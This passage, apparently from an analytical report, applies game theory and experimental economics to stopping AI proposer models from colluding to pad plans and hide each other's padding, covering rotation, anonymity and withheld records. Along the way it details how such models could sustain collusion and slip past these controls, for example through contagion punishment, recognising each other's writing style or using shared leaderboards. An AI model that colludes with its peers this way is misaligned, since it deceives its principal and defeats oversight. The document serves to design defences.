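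*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* compared organisations that replaced one member at a time with organisations that replaced both members at once, and found at best weak evidence that overlapping terms help people cooperate. When terms overlapped, newcomers did respond to the organisation's history, as the theory predicts, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially. I would therefore put more effort into enlarging the pool of models and changing them often than into avoiding overlap, provided that newcomers do not receive their predecessors' notes.

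### How rotation affected people

Human experiments have tested rotation more directly. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had 344 undergraduates play a prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 20 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 30 cents and the other nothing. After every round there was a 90 per cent chance of another.

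Some students kept the same partner until the game ended, while others got a random partner from their group each round. All the students were anonymous. Cooperation between students corresponds to collusion between proposers, so a principal would want it to be low.

| Matching | Group size | Rounds in which students cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout a game | 14 | 55% |
| New random partner each round | 14 | 7.5% |
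| New random partner, with the partner's last choice shown | 14 | 17% |
| New random partner, with the average payoff in the partner's last round shown | 14 | 18% |
| Same partner throughout a game | 6 | 51% |
| New random partner each round | 6 | 15% |

In the first round, students with fixed and random partners cooperated at similar rates. In groups of 14, cooperation between fixed partners then rose from 46 per cent in the first half of a session to 63 per cent in the second, while cooperation between random partners fell from 10.5 to 4.5 per cent. A principal that starts rotating its proposers should therefore not judge the result by the first few jobs.

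In four sessions, Duffy and Ochs also changed the matching partway through. Cooperation dropped at once and soon approached zero when students switched from fixed to random partners, and it rose just as readily when they switched from random to fixed. Rotation had stopped the students from cooperating, but they were still willing to. In three further sessions, 28 of 42 students said beforehand that they would cooperate if enough of the others did, and on average they wanted eight of the other thirteen to do so. Under random matching, these 28 cooperated in only 6.5 per cent of rounds. If AI proposers respond in the same way, a principal that stops rotating them should expect collusion to return.

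In theory, cooperation could have survived random matching if each student who met a defector had then defected against everyone, spreading the punishment through the group. Duffy and Ochs calculated that this threat could sustain full cooperation in groups of up to 30, but the students did not manage to use it.

The result cannot be attributed to rotation alone, because the students were also unable to recognise each other. Had they been able to, punishing only the partner who defected would have been enough to sustain cooperation in a group of six, given these payoffs and a 90 per cent chance of continuing. For AI proposers, the experiment is therefore evidence for combining rotation with anonymity, but it does not show how well rotation would work among models that know each other's names.

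In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) studied a situation closer to that of the proposers, because the cooperation harms a third party. The German federal government had recently ordered regular staff rotation in sensitive posts to prevent corruption. In Abbink's game, a player acting as a firm could send up to 9 talers, the experimental currency, to a player acting as an official, who received three times the amount.

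The official then chose between an honest decision, worth 36 talers to each player, and a favourable one, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to the official. The favourable decision took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session, more in total than the pair could gain. The instructions never mentioned bribery, and every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

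Abbink had 54 people play 30 rounds with a random new partner each time, and compared them with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. The average bribe was 1.65 talers with changing partners, compared with 2.93 in fixed pairs, and harmful decisions occurred in 14.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 43.3 per cent. Part of the effect came from the officials, who were less likely to return the favour even when bribed.

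Officials in fixed pairs had reason to expect a reward, because firms offered 3.43 talers more after a favourable decision than after an honest one. With rotation the difference was only 1.20 talers, which means that firms still let their experience with one official affect what they offered the next.

Abbink drew each firm's partner from a group of three officials but told the players only that the matching was random, so that the group would seem larger than it was. Rotation still worked, even though a firm met the same official again in one round out of three on average. The players' beliefs about their chances of meeting again mattered, and a principal does not need to tell its proposers how large the pool is.

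Even so, one round in seven ended in a harmful decision, although selfish players in a single round should neither bribe nor return favours. Abbink points out that cities have bribed their way to hosting the Olympic Games with no prospect of dealing with the same committee members again. He also warns that public goods experiments, in which group members choose how much to pay into a common fund, gave mixed results. In some, strangers contributed less than fixed groups, but in one they contributed more.

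Later bribery experiments support his main finding but differ on whose behaviour changes. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers than to regular partners. German firms seem to have anticipated this, since they bribed strangers less often and offered them less.

In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. By analogy, proposers in a rotating pool might keep padding their plans while their rivals start to report the padding. The company should therefore measure how much padding goes unreported as well as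 the total amount.

All these experiments used people, who seem to have noticed that a new partner could not reward or punish them later. Language models may not adjust as easily, since the habit in *Sticky Collusion* persisted after a change of partner.

### When two versions count as one model

The size of a pool is less obvious for models than for people. The company might list six models that are two versions each from three developers. If B treats A and its update, A.1, as the same partner, then replacing A with A.1 does not end their relationship. If this is true of all three developers' models and the company always draws from two different developers, the pool works like a pool of three, and the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.88.

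Idowu and colleagues also raise the problem of identity, but they worry that a developer could change 1 per cent of a penalised model's parameters and release it under a new name to escape the penalty. They see no agreed point at which a modified model becomes a new one. The same uncertainty affects rotation, because such a small change may not alter how the model behaves towards its partners.

Idowu and colleagues list rotating model versions among their remedies, alongside retraining agents on fresh data and moving them between groups of tasks. They also suggest continually adding new agents, since outsiders that have not learned the collusive strategy can destabilise it. But an updated version of a model may not be an outsider in this sense, because they also warn that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same behaviour without communicating. Keppo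 and colleagues' results with pairs of a larger and a smaller model are consistent with that warning.

Retiring a version may not shorten its horizon either. *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) analyses games between successive generations of short-lived players whose preferences match those of players who live for ever. If training made A pursue its successors' rewards as well as its own, A could have reason to protect an arrangement that would benefit only A.1. We don't know whether any current model has such preferences, and the company should not assume that a model near retirement will be candid.

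The company can test whether A.1 counts as a separate member by adapting the planted breach. It has A report the padding in B's plan, then copies B's memory and runs the next job twice, once with A.1 as B's partner and once with an unrelated model. Both partners submit the same plan with the same planted flaws. If B reports more flaws in A.1's plan, it is punishing A.1 for what A did, and A and A.1 should share one place in the pool.

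The test should also run in the other direction, with B exposing A before A.1 takes over. If A.1 reports more of B's flaws than an unrelated model does, it may have learned of the breach from A's notes, and the company can repeat the run without the notes. If the difference disappears, withholding the notes is enough to stop A.1 from continuing A's punishment of B. A and A.1 may still share habits from training, and pairing each with a model it has no history with would help reveal them.

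## Hiding the proposers' identities from one another

Rotation makes A and B meet less often, but when they do meet, B can still punish A if it knows who A is. Anonymity prevents B from identifying A. In a pool of six, a proposer that cannot tell its partners apart has a one in five chance of guessing which one it is facing, so it cannot single out the model that exposed it. But it can still punish everyone it meets, and economists have proved that this threat can be enough to sustain cooperation among strangers.

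### What the company has to remove

The company should randomly assign the proposers new labels, such as "Plan 1" and "Plan 2", for every job. If A always got "Plan 1", the other proposers could soon identify it by that label. Labels have to stay the same within a job so that a model can answer criticism of its plan.

The company also has to remove model names from prompts and from everything attached to a plan, such as the author field of a file. Response times and computing costs can identify a model too. The company can also rewrite each plan into a common format, with the same headings and units, before any other proposer reads it.

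| Step | What it hides | Can the principal undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| New random labels for each job | Which model wrote which plan | Yes, with a private key linking labels to models |
| Removing names, times and costs from rivals' copies | Clues outside the text | Yes, if it keeps the originals |
| Rewriting plans into a common format | Habits of wording and layout | Not from the rewritten copy |

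Only the rewriting destroys information. The company can keep the original, but B cannot criticise anything that the rewriting left out. Suppose A asks for a second test server "in case the first import fails", and the rewritten plan lists two test servers without the reason. B then never sees the phrase that would have shown the second server was padding. It would be safer to have a program copy every figure and its stated reason into a form, and to rewrite only the surrounding prose.

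None of this helps if the pool contains only A and B, since each knows who the other must be.

### How a breach spreads through six models

Models using a contagion strategy punish everyone instead of singling out the culprit. Each model pads and stays silent until it or a partner is candid, and from then on it is candid with every partner. To follow this strategy, a model only needs to remember that it or a partner has been candid.

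Suppose that six models, A to F, work in three pairs at the same time, and the company pairs them anew at random each round. With the payoffs of the running example, events could unfold as follows after A exposes B.

| Round | Pairs | Candid models | A earns | A would have earned by colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, C–D, E–F | A | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | A–C, B–D, E–F | A, B | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | A–D, B–E, C–F | A, B, C, D | 1 | 3 |
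| 4 onwards | Any | All six | 1 | 3 |

In round 2, A and B each win against a partner that has not yet encountered the breach. Their partners, C and D, then become candid too, and in round 3 B spreads the breach to E and C spreads it to F, though none of the six ever learns who started it. A gains a point in each of the first two rounds and loses 2 in every later round.

The breach can spread more slowly because A and B have a one-in-five chance of meeting again in round 2, in which case nobody new becomes candid in that round. All six become candid an average of two and a half rounds after the breach. Taking every possible pairing into account, A does better by colluding if its discount factor is at least about 0.61.

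That is lower than the threshold for models that recognise one another when only the victim punishes. In that case, with everyone working in every round, A would meet B in one round out of five, and collusion would need a discount factor of 0.71. In theory, then, hiding the names prevents punishment by the victim alone but leaves contagion, which is the stronger threat. Models that recognise one another could also use contagion, so anonymity doesn't make collusion easier, but it doesn't rule collusion out either.

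### What economists have proved

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience. In his model, an even number of players meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. They see what happens in their own pair, but not whom they are playing or what happens elsewhere. For any number of players, if they are patient enough, the contagion strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

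The threat must also be credible, and contagion is less credible than the grim trigger between two fixed partners. Pei (2023) explains why in *Lecture 16*, a set of slides on community enforcement. A player who meets a defector in the first round knows that hardly anyone else has been affected. It could keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread and get more rounds with cooperative partners. Kandori therefore also had to assume that a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector, and in a very large group that loss has to be implausibly large.

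In the example with six models, this objection narrowly fails. If B pads once more after A has exposed it, B loses 1 point in that round, whichever model it is paired with. Slowing the spread gains B at most 0.96 points later, however patient it is, so B does better by being candid at once.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed Kandori's extra condition by making the punishment milder. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they forget the breach and start cooperating again. When this amnesty is likely, a player gains less by slowing the contagion, and so has less reason to hold back from punishing. But it must not be so likely that players no longer fear starting a breach. Ellison proved that if players are patient enough, there is always a probability of amnesty that meets both conditions.

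He also showed that the players can do without the random number by splitting one long game into several. Rounds 1, 11 and 21 might belong to the first game, rounds 2, 12 and 22 to the second, and so on, and a breach in one game doesn't affect the others. Each game then has longer gaps between its rounds, which weakens the punishment in the same way. The players need a shared count of the rounds to do this. The company can make both versions harder by keeping the prompts free of job numbers, dates and any other changing figure that every proposer sees.

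Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching* that sufficiently patient anonymous players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could hold it to. The result holds even if some pairs meet more often than others and payoffs differ between players, and the players need no records, messages or shared random numbers. The proof requires only that the set of possible payoffs have full dimension, which roughly means that the players' payoffs can vary independently.

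Their result does not rest on punishing the whole group. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives an example in which one player defects for a set number of rounds while the rest cooperate. If a second player defects, the others meet more defectors than they should and can infer that someone has broken the arrangement. In the company, anonymous proposers could in theory support an unequal deal in which one of them may be candid for a while and the rest must pad.

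Models would need a great deal of coordination to arrive at such a scheme by themselves. Wolitzky suggests that these positive results may seem "too good to be true" and calls the realism of Ellison's refinements debatable. The contagion strategy is a more plausible danger because its rule is short, and a model that became wary of silence after one bad job would already be following something like it.

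### When only two models propose at a time

In these theorems, everyone plays in every round, but the company draws only two models from the pool for each job. If both are candid, or both are colluding, the breach doesn't spread on that job. After the breach, it takes an average of about 8.4 jobs for every model in a pool of six to become candid, and about 57 jobs in a pool of twenty.

As with rotation, the effect on collusion depends on whether a proposer discounts the jobs it sits out.

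| How six models punish a breach | Threshold, counting every job | Threshold, counting only a model's own jobs |
|---|---|---|
| They know one another, and only the victim punishes | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| They are anonymous and use contagion | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| They know one another, and a shared record lets all of them punish the culprit | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Anonymity helps most against the last kind of punishment, because models cannot use a record of who stopped colluding if they cannot recognise that model. It helps against models that would have punished only those that betrayed them, but only if they do not switch to contagion.

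The slower spread also makes the threat less credible among very patient proposers. Suppose A has exposed B, and the company draws B again for the next job. B could pad once more to keep its new partner from becoming candid, and the slower spread makes this delay worth more because each infection takes longer to replace. If B counts every job and has a discount factor above about 0.96, it would rather pad than punish. Proposers this patient would need one of Ellison's milder versions, which gives the company a practical reason to withhold job numbers and dates.

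A larger pool hinders contagion less than it hinders personal revenge. When everyone plays in every round, the number of affected players roughly doubles each round at first, so doubling the pool adds only about one round to the spread. Wolitzky notes that contagion can still work as a deterrent in a very large group, as long as patience rises slightly faster than the logarithm of the group's size. When only two models work at a time, contagion takes many more jobs to spread through a large pool, and a proposer that discounts the future with each job will give it much less weight.

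The company also has to check for agents that stay in place while the proposers change. *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game* (Shichijo, 2012) analyses two players who meet only once and then each meet a third player at random intervals. The third player can tell them apart. With the payoffs chosen, ordinary contagion would need a discount factor of about 0.753 to make the first two cooperate, and the paper sets it at 0.75, slightly below that threshold.

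Cooperation was still possible under a slightly different rule. If the third player meets one of the two in the second round and the other in the third, that other player may defect once without punishment. This prospect raises the value of cooperating at the start to 191.0, while defecting is worth at most 188.1. In the company's case, a permanent reviewer could fill the third player's role, and so could the model that rewrites the plans if proposers deal with it directly. Neither should learn which model it is dealing with or have a stake in how the proposers treat one another.

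### Adding a model that is always candid

The company can exploit contagion by including one model that is always candid. The other models cannot tell it from a colluder that has just stopped colluding, so it can set off the contagion. In a pool of six with one such model, the other five would all become candid after about 11 jobs on average if they followed the strict contagion strategy.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no adaptation, including being more forgiving, sustains cooperation in a large enough group. They assumed that each player has a small independent chance of being a "bad" type that always defects. As the group grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium of the anonymous prisoner's dilemma approaches what the players would earn if all of them always defected. More patience does not help. Among AI proposers, a "bad" type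 is one that defects from collusion by being candid, which is what the principal wants.

The argument rests on two situations in which the group behaves identically. In the first, a player who could cooperate imitates a bad type, and there are also n real bad types. In the second, that player follows its usual strategy and there are n + 1 real bad types. In a large group with random types, n and n + 1 bad types are almost equally likely, so the others cannot treat a group with one extra defector very differently from an ordinary one. Defecting therefore brings almost no punishment, and it always gives a higher payoff in the current round.

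The result depends on uncertainty about how many bad types there are. If the players knew that the number was even, for instance, they could tell from an odd number of defectors that someone had cheated. The company should therefore vary the number of always-candid models and not tell its proposers what it is.

The theorem is much weaker for a small pool. With the running example's payoffs, six models and a one in six chance that each is always candid, Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula limits the models' gain over full candour to 2.3 points per job. Full collusion would gain them only 2 points, so the formula doesn't rule it out. With a thousand models, the limit would be about 0.3 points. No company has a thousand different models, so a principal has to test whether a candid member breaks up collusion in its own pool.

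Still, anonymity has a real advantage. If models recognise one another and meet often, each pair can play its own grim trigger. The five colluders would stop colluding with the candid member but continue with one another, and the company would get an honest check in only 5 of the 15 possible pairs. If names are hidden, the colluders can't tell which member is candid, so its conduct leads them to suspect every partner. A principal that has trained one proposer to be candid would therefore do well to hide which one it is.

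According to Wolitzky, members of a large group with a few bad types cannot sustain cooperation just by recognising one another if any two of them rarely meet. They can if partners also gossip about everyone else's standing, because they then know whom to punish. A message channel between proposers could therefore undo much of what a large pool and a candid member achieve, especially if the models also learn one another's identities.

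### What people do when they are anonymous

People seem to be worse at contagion than the theory allows, and Duffy and Ochs's students rarely cooperated when their partners kept changing. But anonymous participants in other laboratory economies have sustained cooperation when their interaction had no fixed end. Monitoring and opportunities to punish increased cooperation, and most participants punished selectively. Hidden identities make selective punishment difficult, so these results favour anonymity as long as the proposers have no other way to identify a defector. However, they give the company no reason to expect anonymity to eliminate collusion.

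Hiding identities can remove favouritism that rests on fear of punishment. Wolitzky reports an experiment in Kampala in which people decided how much money to give to a recipient. They were equally generous to members of their own ethnic group and to others when the recipient could not see who was giving, but gave substantially more to members of their own group when the recipient could. The researchers obtained similar results in a prisoner's dilemma in which a third party could punish, and found little sign that altruism within groups explained the difference.

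Retaliation was also a problem on eBay, the online marketplace, where buyers and sellers used to rate one another after a sale. A buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Wolitzky cites research on transactions from 2006 and 2007 in which the two ratings were highly correlated. Sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers, probably because it was concerned about retaliation.

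eBay did not hide anyone's identity; it took away the means of hitting back. The company could do the same within a job by letting A criticise B's plan without letting B criticise A's. It would lose half of the criticism, so it could reserve this for cases in which B still seems to recognise A. It could also collect both criticisms before showing either one, which prevents retaliation on the same job and loses nothing.

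### Whether a language model stays anonymous

A model's plans can reveal which model wrote them even without a name. The model may favour certain headings, put its assumptions in a certain order or always add a safety margin of the same size. A common format hides some of these habits, but the model's technical choices have to remain because they are part of the plan.

Anonymity doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose that B recognises A on a fraction s of the jobs they share, and never mistakes another model for A. If only the victim punishes, the expected punishment shrinks in the same proportion, and the formula for random pairs becomes

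d ≥ 1/(1 + 2qs)

where q is again the chance that a given pair gets the next job. In a pool of six, counting every job, the threshold rises from 0.88 to 0.94 if B recognises A half the time. This is about the same gain as enlarging the pool from six models to eight or nine, and it costs the company no extra models. It does nothing against contagion, which needs no recognition.

The company can test how well its precautions hide which model wrote a plan. It can give a copy of B several old plans from each of the other five models, then ask it to match new plans to the models that wrote them. Guessing would be right one time in five. The company can repeat the test with the original plans, with plans that have the names removed, and with fully rewritten plans to see how much each step contributes. It should also include some of B's own plans, because a model that recognises its own work may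 be able to coordinate with a copy of itself without any threat.

Labels affect how models treat one another's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had five copies of a model answer the same question. Each copy then saw one other copy's answer beside its own and answered again. When the two answers differed, the researchers counted how often a copy switched to its peer's answer and how often it kept its own.

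The researchers tested four models on three sets of questions, and in most cases the copies switched more often than they held firm. With Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the share of copies that switched exceeded the share that held firm by 0.608. When the researchers removed the labels that marked each answer as the model's own or its peer's, the difference fell to 0.024. In a few cases, such as Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, the copies tended to keep their own answers.

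Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a copy starts with some confidence in each possible answer and adds weight for every answer it reads, w₁ for its own and w₂ for its peer's. The difference between switching and holding firm then has two parts. One is the copy's prior confidence in its peer's answer minus its prior confidence in its own. The other is w₂ − w₁, which depends only on the labels. Between copies of one model the first part averages zero, so the drop from 0.608 to 0.024 suggests that the labels produced nearly all the difference.

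This result is evidence of bias, not collusion, because the copies had nothing to gain from one another and no later rounds in which to punish each other. The small remaining difference doesn't show that models fail to recognise each other by style, since copies of one model write alike. But the result does give the company another reason to remove labels, because a proposer that defers to any plan marked as a colleague's may overlook padding even if it has made no deal.

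Deference also complicates the company's tests. If B reports more flaws once the labels are gone, it may have stopped fearing retaliation, or it may only have stopped deferring. To tell which, the company can plant a breach in which A exposes B, then run B's next job twice, with the same plan written once in A's style and once in another model's. If B reports more flaws in the version in A's style, it has recognised A and is punishing it. If B reports more flaws in both versions than it did in a run without the breach, it may have begun to punish everyone.

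## Hiding past proposals and outcomes

Hiding the proposers' names during a job does little good if the company later shows every model who objected to whose plan. But a proposer that never learns how its plans turned out can't correct its mistakes, so the company will want to give it some feedback. After each job, a proposer might learn what its rival proposed, who objected to which plan, which plan the company chose, and what reward it earned.

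| What a proposer learns | How it helps to police collusion | How it helps honest work |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's plan | Shows whether the rival padded | Offers better methods to copy |
| Objections, with names | Identify the model that broke ranks | The objection points to a flaw, but the name adds nothing |
| Which plan won | A win for a lean plan suggests a breach | Shows what the company values |
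| Its own reward | A 0 instead of a 3 reveals that its partner was candid | Shows how well it did, but not why |

The company can often pass on the useful part and withhold the rest. If A objects that B's plan pays for a test server that no step uses, B can learn from the objection without seeing A's name. B can still infer from an unsigned objection that its partner was candid, unless the company also checks some plans itself and passes on all objections in the same form. In that case, B knows that someone found the padding, but not whether its partner did.

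A proposer learns little from seeing its reward, but the reward is very useful for punishing others that don't collude. A firm always knows its own profits, but a language model in use sees its score only if someone puts it in the prompt, so the company can leave it out. Leaving it out also avoids teaching models to approve work they have not checked, as scores did in the verification game. But if the company is training the models on these jobs, the rewards change the models' behaviour even if the models can't see them.

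If another agent carries out the chosen plan, neither proposer needs to know which plan won. Hiding the rival's plan from a proposer is a greater loss, because the proposer could learn the most from it. The company could collect good methods from many plans in a common guide that doesn't reveal who used them or when.

### How a shared record undoes rotation

Rotation works because A rarely meets the model it exposed. If every model can read who broke ranks, A's next partner can punish it instead. In a pool of N models, the company draws A for a fraction 2/N of the jobs. If all the others punish A, it loses 2 points on each of those jobs, and its expected loss is

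2 × (2/N) × d/(1 − d)

Exposing B gained A 1 point, so collusion holds if

d ≥ 1/(1 + 4/N)

| Models in the pool | Threshold if only the wronged model punishes | Threshold if every model punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 21 | 0.991 | 0.84 |

To deter proposers with a discount factor of 0.99, the company would need 397 models instead of 21. If a proposer discounts only between its own jobs, the threshold stays at one third regardless of pool size, so rotation has no effect.

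People seem to make only modest use of records of past behaviour. In Duffy and Ochs's study, students who could see a new partner's last choice still cooperated far less than students with fixed partners. Language models may use such records more. In Keppo and colleagues' study, DeepSeek sellers lost most of their markup when one of them couldn't see its rival's past prices.

A company could create a shared record without meaning to. If, to encourage candour, it keeps a leaderboard that credits each model for the flaws it finds, colluding proposers could use the leaderboard as a list of models to punish. They could use comments in a code repository the same way if they can read them.

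### How little a partner has to see

Economists have worked out how little players need to know about a stranger's past to sustain cooperation. Their results depend on g, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and l, the amount it loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are measured relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

In the running example, mutual silence is worth 2 points more than mutual candour. Exposing a silent partner gains 1 point, so g is 1/2. Padding beside a candid partner loses 1 point, so l is also 1/2.

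Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, give each player a record that counts only that player's defections. Two players who meet see only each other's counts, and they cooperate only if both counts are below a limit, K. For proposers, the leaderboard would supply the count. Some cooperative acts are mistakenly recorded as defections, so K has to be high enough to allow for a few. But if it is too high, a player with a clean record can defect many times before anyone punishes it.

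The strategy works if players are long-lived, recording errors are rare, and g is less than l/(1 + l). A newcomer will protect its record only if the share of players with good records, μ, is greater than g, because otherwise too few partners would reward it.

A player one mark below the limit must also be willing to defect on a partner with a bad record. If it cooperated, it would lose l but keep its good record, which is worth μ/(1 − μ) further rounds of cooperation on average. It therefore defects only if l is greater than μ/(1 − μ), that is, if μ is less than l/(1 + l). Both conditions can hold only if g is also less than l/(1 + l).

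In the running example, g is 1/2 and the limit is 1/3, so this form of collusion fails. A well-meant penalty could make it work. If the company fines a model 2 points whenever its partner exposes its padding, l rises to 1.5 and the limit to 0.6, and up to 60 per cent of the models could be in good standing and colluding with one another. The fine makes models lose more when they stay silent beside a candid partner, so they become more willing to punish those with bad records.

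Raising the reward for exposing padding has the opposite effect. If exposing it earns 5 points instead of 4, g rises to 1. Clark and colleagues show that when g is at least as large as l, records of a player's own actions can't support any cooperation that players would strictly prefer to continue.

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) lets each player see a small random sample of its partner's past actions towards others. It assumes that a few players act out of fixed habit, which is enough to break down contagion in a very large population. Cooperation can survive if players cooperate after seeing no defections, sometimes defect after seeing one, and defect after seeing two or more. Players could cheat occasionally at almost no risk if nobody punished a single observed defection, but if everybody did, each defection would provoke several more and cooperation would collapse.

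With the running example's payoffs and two past jobs visible, only one model in six needs to punish a single exposure to cancel out A's gain from exposing B. That gain is 1 point. On average, two later partners see the exposure, each has a one-in-six chance of punishing A, and A loses 3 points each time it is punished, so its expected loss is also 1 point.

This strategy requires g to be less than l, and in the running example they are equal. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is still possible in this borderline case, but a small group of players who behaved differently could displace it.

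Sometimes a less detailed record makes collusion easier. If players see only whether a partner's past meetings ended in conflict, not who caused it, the condition becomes g < (1 + l)/2. The running example meets it easily, because (1 + l)/2 is 0.75. A model that expects its partner to be candid can be candid too without making its own record worse, since the job will count as disputed anyway. The company should not assume that a history marked only "agreed" or "disputed" is harmless.

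Records are most useful to colluders when they show both what a player did and what its partners did to it. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that a running record of this kind can support cooperation whatever the payoffs. It lets others distinguish a model that defected from one that was only punishing another's defection.

| What a new partner can see | Condition for collusion | Exposing padding earns 4 | Exposing padding earns 5 |
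|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model has been candid | g < l/(1 + l) | Fails | Fails |
| A few of the model's own past actions | g < l | Borderline | Fails |
| Whether a few past jobs ended in dispute | g < (1 + l)/2 | Holds | Fails |
| What the model did on a few jobs when its partner padded | None | Holds | Holds |
| A running record of both sides' actions | None | Holds | Holds |

These results apply to very large populations of patient players. A pool of six can also use contagion, which needs no record, so "fails" in the table doesn't mean the company is safe. The results are more useful for deciding which fields to remove first. The company should start with fields that show what a model's partners did to it or whether a job ended in dispute.

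A system that has to show some record of each model's own conduct could let any model replace its record with a clean one at any time. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) found in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* that such records cannot support cooperation in strict equilibrium if players can erase them.

### Why some cartels hide data from their own members

Colluders can benefit from knowing less, and some cartels seem to have understood this. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes a graphite cartel whose members passed round a calculator and secretly entered their own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and a type of plastic sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. This secrecy is puzzling if transparency always helps a cartel to catch cheats.

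Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that detailed data also help a cartel member cheat at the right moment. In their model, each firm has a home market that it can supply most cheaply. The firms agree to charge the monopoly price at home and stay out of one another's markets.

Demand varies, so a firm gains most by invading a rival's market when demand there is high. A firm can choose that moment if it sees its rivals' recent prices and sales, and otherwise has to guess. When firms know less, an invasion is less profitable on average, so they need less patience to keep the agreement.

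Suppose we change the running example so that A and B always work together, and exposing B earns A 4 points on half of the jobs and 6 on the other half. If A can tell from past results which kind of job is coming, it can wait for a 6-point job and gain 3 points by exposing B. Deterring this requires a discount factor of at least 0.6. If A can't tell the jobs apart, exposing B gains it 2 points on average, and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough, so the company would make collusion easier by hiding past results.

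The theorem holds only where information has none of its usual benefits for a cartel. Each firm must be certain to notice when a rival enters its home market, be able to set its best price at home without its rivals' data, and know enough about costs to punish an intruder as harshly as possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky also give the opposite result, that better information never makes collusion harder, for firms that know the state of demand and act only on public information.

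Proposers could meet these conditions if they divided the work by speciality. A might pad its database plans and B its security plans, while each submits a deliberately weak plan in the other's field. If B broke the deal, A would notice at once because it would lose a database job. A could also pad its database plans without seeing the history of security jobs, which would help it mainly in choosing when to take a security job from B.

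I expect this effect to be small in most deployments, because the brief for a job usually shows how valuable it is, whatever the proposers know about earlier jobs. The effect also matters less for criticism than for the plans themselves, because a model that reads its rival's plan before commenting on it can already see how much padding it could expose.

The effect could be larger when proposers submit plans without seeing each other's. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a bidding ring that kept the winning bid secret from the members it had chosen to lose when it feared that someone would defect. A member that wanted to cheat then didn't know how low it had to bid to win. Similarly, A can use B's past plans to judge roughly how lean its own must be to win. Hiding those plans makes this harder, so A has less reason to undercut B.

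Hiding only part of the information may be the worst choice. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, two firms receive signals about demand in each other's markets and about invasions of their own markets, and both kinds of signal become more accurate together. The firms need the same patience to collude when they learn nothing as when they learn everything, and less patience at every level in between. With partial information, a firm that invades may be caught even though it misjudged demand and won nothing. This is a single example with particular assumptions, but it means the company can't assume that each further step in hiding data makes collusion harder.

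Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of price-fixing defend themselves by pointing out how little information they shared. The theory suggests that proposers that know little about one another's results could still be colluding, so the company can't rule out collusion just because it hid those results.

### Delayed and aggregated feedback

Idowu and colleagues suggest partial disclosure, in which agents see only aggregated figures, and only after a delay. They also suggest giving each agent a different, partly overlapping view, so that it can't tell a breach of a collusive agreement from a gap in its own information. There is a precedent in container shipping, where the European Commission made companies stop publicly announcing intended price rises but did not fine them.

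Delay weakens a shared record because A can go on exposing its partners until the others find out. Suppose that the company hides names during jobs and releases the full record m jobs late, and that nobody punishes A before then. In a pool of six, collusion holds if

dᵐ⁺¹ ≥ 1 − 2d/3

With no delay, this gives the threshold of 0.60. A delay of three jobs raises it to 0.82, and a delay of ten jobs raises it to 0.92. But anonymous models can already collude at 0.82 through contagion, so a delay longer than three jobs adds little against models that would use contagion. Delay also works poorly against very patient proposers. If their discount factor is 0.99, the record would have to arrive more than a hundred jobs late to deter them.

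The main argument for delaying the release of past proposals and outcomes is that a good method is still useful a month later, while a more distant punishment does less to deter colluders from cheating on each other. However, Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 1991 result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce in which delaying information made cooperation easier, because players had fewer chances to adapt their cheating to what they had just learned.

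Aggregated feedback hides who did what, but only if enough models contribute to the total. Awaya and Krishna (2020) report in *Information exchange in cartels* that competition authorities object to firms exchanging detailed data but allow them to exchange aggregates. They mention an exception in Japan, where the authority refused to let titanium sponge producers share even a total. There were only two firms, so each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. A and B could do the same if the company reported their combined padding.

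In a larger pool, if the company announces that one model exposed a partner this week, only the two models on that job know which pair it was, but every model learns that the collusion has broken down. If they all become candid with everyone, A loses 2 points on each of its later jobs, just as it would if they knew its name. The threshold in a pool of six falls to 0.60 again. An anonymous total can therefore do as much harm as a record with names, because the punishment doesn't have to spread slowly from model to model. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that industry totals could likewise alert a whole cartel to a price cut.

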